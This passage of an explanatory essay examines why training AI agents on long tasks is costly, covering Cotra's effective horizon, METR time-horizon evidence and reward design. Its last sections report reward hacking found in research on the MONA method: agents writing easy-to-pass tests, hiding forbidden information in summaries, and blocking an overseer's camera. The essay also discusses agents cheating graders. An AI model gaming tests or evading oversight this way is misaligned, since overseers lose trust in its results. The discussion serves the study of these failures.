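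The wait is longer when episodes vary in length. If one episode in 20 takes 16 hours instead of eight, 92% of batches contain at least one 16-hour episode, and training takes 128 days. Most of the machines are idle for nearly half of that time.

Larger batches help if the agent can learn with fewer updates. Twenty updates with 500 episodes each would take just under a week. But a larger batch only makes each update less noisy, and there is a limit to how much one update can safely change the policy.

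### Training on episodes from an older policy

In *asynchronous* training, each agent starts a new episode as soon as it finishes the last, using the newest policy available, and the learner updates the policy whenever enough episodes have come in. With 500 agents, 50 episodes finish every 48 minutes on average, so 200 updates take about a week instead of 67 days. The agents still work for 80,000 hours in total, so the training doesn't cost less.

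The drawback is that the data are out of date. The learner makes ten updates during an eight-hour episode, so by the end its data come from a policy that is ten updates old. PPO's probability ratios can correct for this, but the ratio for a whole episode becomes unreliable when the episode is long. Ratios for single tokens avoid that problem, but they don't account for the possibility that the new policy would never have reached the same situations.

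Asynchronous training also favours short episodes at the start. If an agent gives up after one hour when stuck but needs eight hours to succeed, the learner receives only failures for the first eight hours. GRPO would learn nothing from them, and a method with a poorly chosen baseline could train the agent to avoid everything it tried.

### Restarting from the middle

Restarting from a saved state lets the agent skip the early part of a task, so fifty attempts at the last hour of an eight-hour task take 50 agent-hours instead of 400.

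An agent could therefore learn a task backwards, starting with 25 updates on the last hour, then 25 on the last two hours, and so on up to the full eight. The 200 updates would take 900 hours, or about 38 days, and use 45,000 agent-hours instead of 80,000. The agent would also succeed more often early in training, because it would have less left to do. This method requires saved states from which success is still possible, and for a task the agent can't yet complete, those would probably have to come from a person's work.

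Restarts can also show which decision mattered. Comparing two options at the end of the second hour, with 30 six-hour continuations each, takes 60 × 6 = 360 agent-hours. The same comparison at the end of the seventh hour takes 60 agent-hours, because each continuation lasts only one hour. Early decisions therefore take the most agent time to judge this way, and the final score also gives the least guidance about them.

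None of this works when a task involves a real customer, market or laboratory experiment, because engineers can't save their state.

### Replacing the slow parts with a simulation

A faster model shortens only the part of an episode in which the model is working. If a model spends six hours of an eight-hour episode writing and two waiting for tests, a model ten times as fast finishes in 2.6 hours, and no model can finish in less than two. A simulation can shorten the waiting, for example by having a language model play a customer who answers in seconds instead of the next day.

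Someone has to build the simulation, and any errors in it act like a grader's systematic errors, because the agent may learn to rely on something that works only in the simulation.

Sometimes the outcome of a task takes much longer to arrive than the agent takes to do its work. An agent that chooses which company to invest in may finish in an hour, but the result isn't known for years. Waiting uses almost no agent-hours, but it delays the training update unless a simulation or an early estimate can replace the result.

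### Cotra's effective horizon length

The relationship between the length of a task and the cost of training played a large part in a well-known forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. For models built like today's neural networks, her formula was

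training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model uses per *subjective second*. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person has in one second, such as reading about four words. The model needs K·P^α samples, where P is its number of parameters and K and α are constants estimated from earlier models. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in each sample.

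Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes Cotra's H as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model makes it better or worse. This can be a single word for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be several years of data for a model that runs a company. H is unrelated to Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, which measures how far ahead a simple search has to look.

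In one example, Cotra considers a model that learns to pick up a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes an effective horizon of one subjective hour and at least 3 billion parameters. The formula then gives about 65 billion one-hour samples. Training on them would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If one minute were enough to tell whether a change had helped, the cost would be about $3 million.

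In this formula, the number of samples depends on the size of the model but not on H, so training compute grows in proportion to the length of a sample, as it does under the horizon-free bounds. But one of Cotra's samples can span many episodes. If the score is so noisy that it takes 100 episodes to see whether a change helped, all 100 count as one sample.

Cotra thought H could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three parts.

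| Effective horizon | Median length | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

Her main argument for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She thought engineers were unlikely to design such a learning method by hand, so training would have to discover it. Evolution had selected animals for how well they learned over lifetimes of months or years, and telling which of two models learns better might take a similar amount of experience.

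She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. The long part of a task may be simple to learn even if the task as a whole is not. For example, learning to walk may take a million samples of one step each, while learning which way to walk takes 100 samples of 10,000 steps each. The average sample is then about two steps long. Similarly, games of the video game Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's agent reached a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because the agent's quick reactions in combat made up for mediocre strategy.

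The result depends heavily on how much of the training data has to be long. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the samples goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, up to a timescale of about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. She wrote that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

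### Criticism and later evidence

One objection is that the effective horizon combines several things. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post about reinforcement learning experiments, distinguishes the number of time steps over which an algorithm counts rewards from Cotra's multiplier on the number of samples. The number of time steps affects the multiplier, but so do other factors. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* attributes the connection mainly to the variance of the gradient estimates, which increases with the horizon and has to be offset with proportionally more samples. This is a property of the policy-gradient methods in common use and not a limit on every algorithm.

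The same post raises doubts about how the number of samples grows with model size. One reader commented that the exponent of this relationship could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. A model of that size would need about 9 times as many samples as GPT-3 at the lowest exponent and about 150,000 times as many at the highest. These two estimates differ by a larger factor than horizons of 30 seconds and nine hours do.

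Scott Alexander (2026) concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the forecast was about 20 years too late, mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress, which is unrelated to the horizon. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the gain was about 200% according to later data. Better algorithms, growing investment and cheaper chips together increased effective computation 10.7-fold per year, instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

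Alexander argues that the choice of horizon made little difference, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out and the forecast spanned 12 orders of magnitude. A long horizon also causes less delay when available computation grows quickly. If samples have to be 1,000 times as long, the required computation becomes available 5.4 years later at the expected rate of growth, but only 2.9 years later at the actual rate.

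He also compares Cotra's horizons with METR's measurements and suggests that seconds were too short, and that years were probably too long because people can divide most long projects into parts. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed for each training sample. A model trained on short samples might complete long tasks because its skills carry over.

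### Did the ability to do long tasks come from training on long tasks?

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) puts METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when she made her forecasts for 2026, at about five hours of human work. She calculated that the trend up to 2025 would bring the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In spring 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes this limit to the tasks behind the original measurements, most of which took people eight hours or less.

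These results don't show that Anthropic trained the model on 16-hour tasks. If an agent makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate, a horizon of 16 hours means a 4.2% risk of failure per hour, and halving that risk doubles the horizon. The agent could learn to halve it by practising on one-hour tasks. Sixteen attempts at a one-hour task add up to 16 hours of work, so about half of all such groups would contain a failure to learn from.

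METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, supports this explanation. It attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. An agent can practise all of these in short episodes.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another sign that length alone isn't the main difficulty. He reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside this range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, and the early part of METR's trend may not have required any training on longer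 tasks.

Data from OpenAI also suggest that the kind of work matters more than its length. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If every hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply only 21% on the longer ones, considerably less than the estimated 35%. Across kinds of task, success ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

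But the ability to do long tasks may not carry over to work that differs much from what companies train their models on. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents can complete grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's measurements imply. He suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them.

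Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier. We would expect this pattern if training on checkable tasks produced most of the gains. The pattern doesn't show how long those training tasks were, because work that is hard to check also tends to be long.

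Training on long tasks would have been feasible. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a 16-hour task takes it four hours, and 200 successive updates take 33 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold per year since 2024, and effective computation grew at almost the same rate. So even if the computation needed for training were proportional to the length of the task, companies could have supported this growth, provided they used most of the extra computation for longer episodes. The post predicts that horizons will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

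Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of a model for the same number of agent-hours, one on one-hour tasks and the other on eight-hour tasks, and testing both on 16-hour tasks. The small experiments with Sudoku puzzles and workflows in the last section gave conflicting results. For the largest models, only the companies that trained them know how long the training episodes were and how many they used.

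Outside evaluators may not be able to fill this gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Details of how a company trains its models on long tasks could probably help competitors too.

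### What should the reward be?

80,000 agent-hours is enough time for 9.6 million 30-second episodes but only 10,000 eight-hour episodes. If each episode is scored only on its outcome, the eight-hour episodes yield about a thousandth as many scores in the same total time.

Each of those scores is also harder to check. If a person needs an hour to judge the result of an eight-hour task, judging all 10,000 takes about five working years. Checking a random sample of 500 would take 500 hours, and the sample would almost certainly include a case of cheating if the agent had cheated in 1% of episodes, but the chance would be only 39% if it had cheated in 0.1%. Cheating can spread quickly to more episodes once the agent has found a method that works, so the checks have to continue throughout training.

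Process rewards are more plentiful, but someone has to specify what a good step is. A rule that rewards a coding agent for running tests may produce an agent that runs tests needlessly. Cotra suggests that people could instead reward actions they expect to lead to good results, much as adults praise children for doing homework or brushing their teeth. She adds that predicting human approval may be easier than doing the task. In that case, a model trained on a fairly small number of human judgements could score millions of steps.

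### Learning from approval

*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) turned this idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score by preparing an unwanted trick in one step and carrying it out in another.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward later in the episode. Under MONA, an action depends only on

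r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward for that step and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it. An agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. If it prepares a trick that the overseer doesn't understand, it gets no credit when the trick pays off.

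Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, the model summarised a loan application and then used the summary to decide on it. It learned to write summaries containing hidden information about the applicant that it wasn't supposed to use. In the third, an agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented these behaviours in all three environments without the overseer having to detect them.

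MONA lowers the measured score because the tricks earn more reward. That was intended in these tests, but MONA also gives up honest strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. A chess player trained this way would never learn to sacrifice a queen if the overseer couldn't see what the sacrifice was for. If the overseer instead judged each move by how the game turned out, later rewards would again influence earlier actions, and the tricks could return.

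Small errors in the overseer's estimates can also add up. If each estimate is off by at most η, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2η per step, or 2ηH over an episode of H steps. With 48 ten-minute steps and errors of up to 0.5% of the maximum reward, the agent could lose up to 48% of the maximum reward.

MONA can also shorten training, because it treats each step as a contextual bandit, so the learner can update without waiting for the episode to end. If the agents in a batch are at different stages of the task, 200 updates with ten-minute steps take 33 hours instead of 67 days. But 10,000 episodes would require 480,000 approvals, which would take a person about four working years at one minute each, so a model would probably have to give most of them.

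Longer steps reduce both the number of approvals and the possible loss. With eight one-hour steps, the overseer gives 80,000 approvals, and errors of the same size cause a loss of at most 8 percentage points. The 200 updates then take about eight days, and the agent can learn any trick it can prepare and carry out within an hour. The overseer therefore has to judge a full hour of work at a time and notice such tricks.
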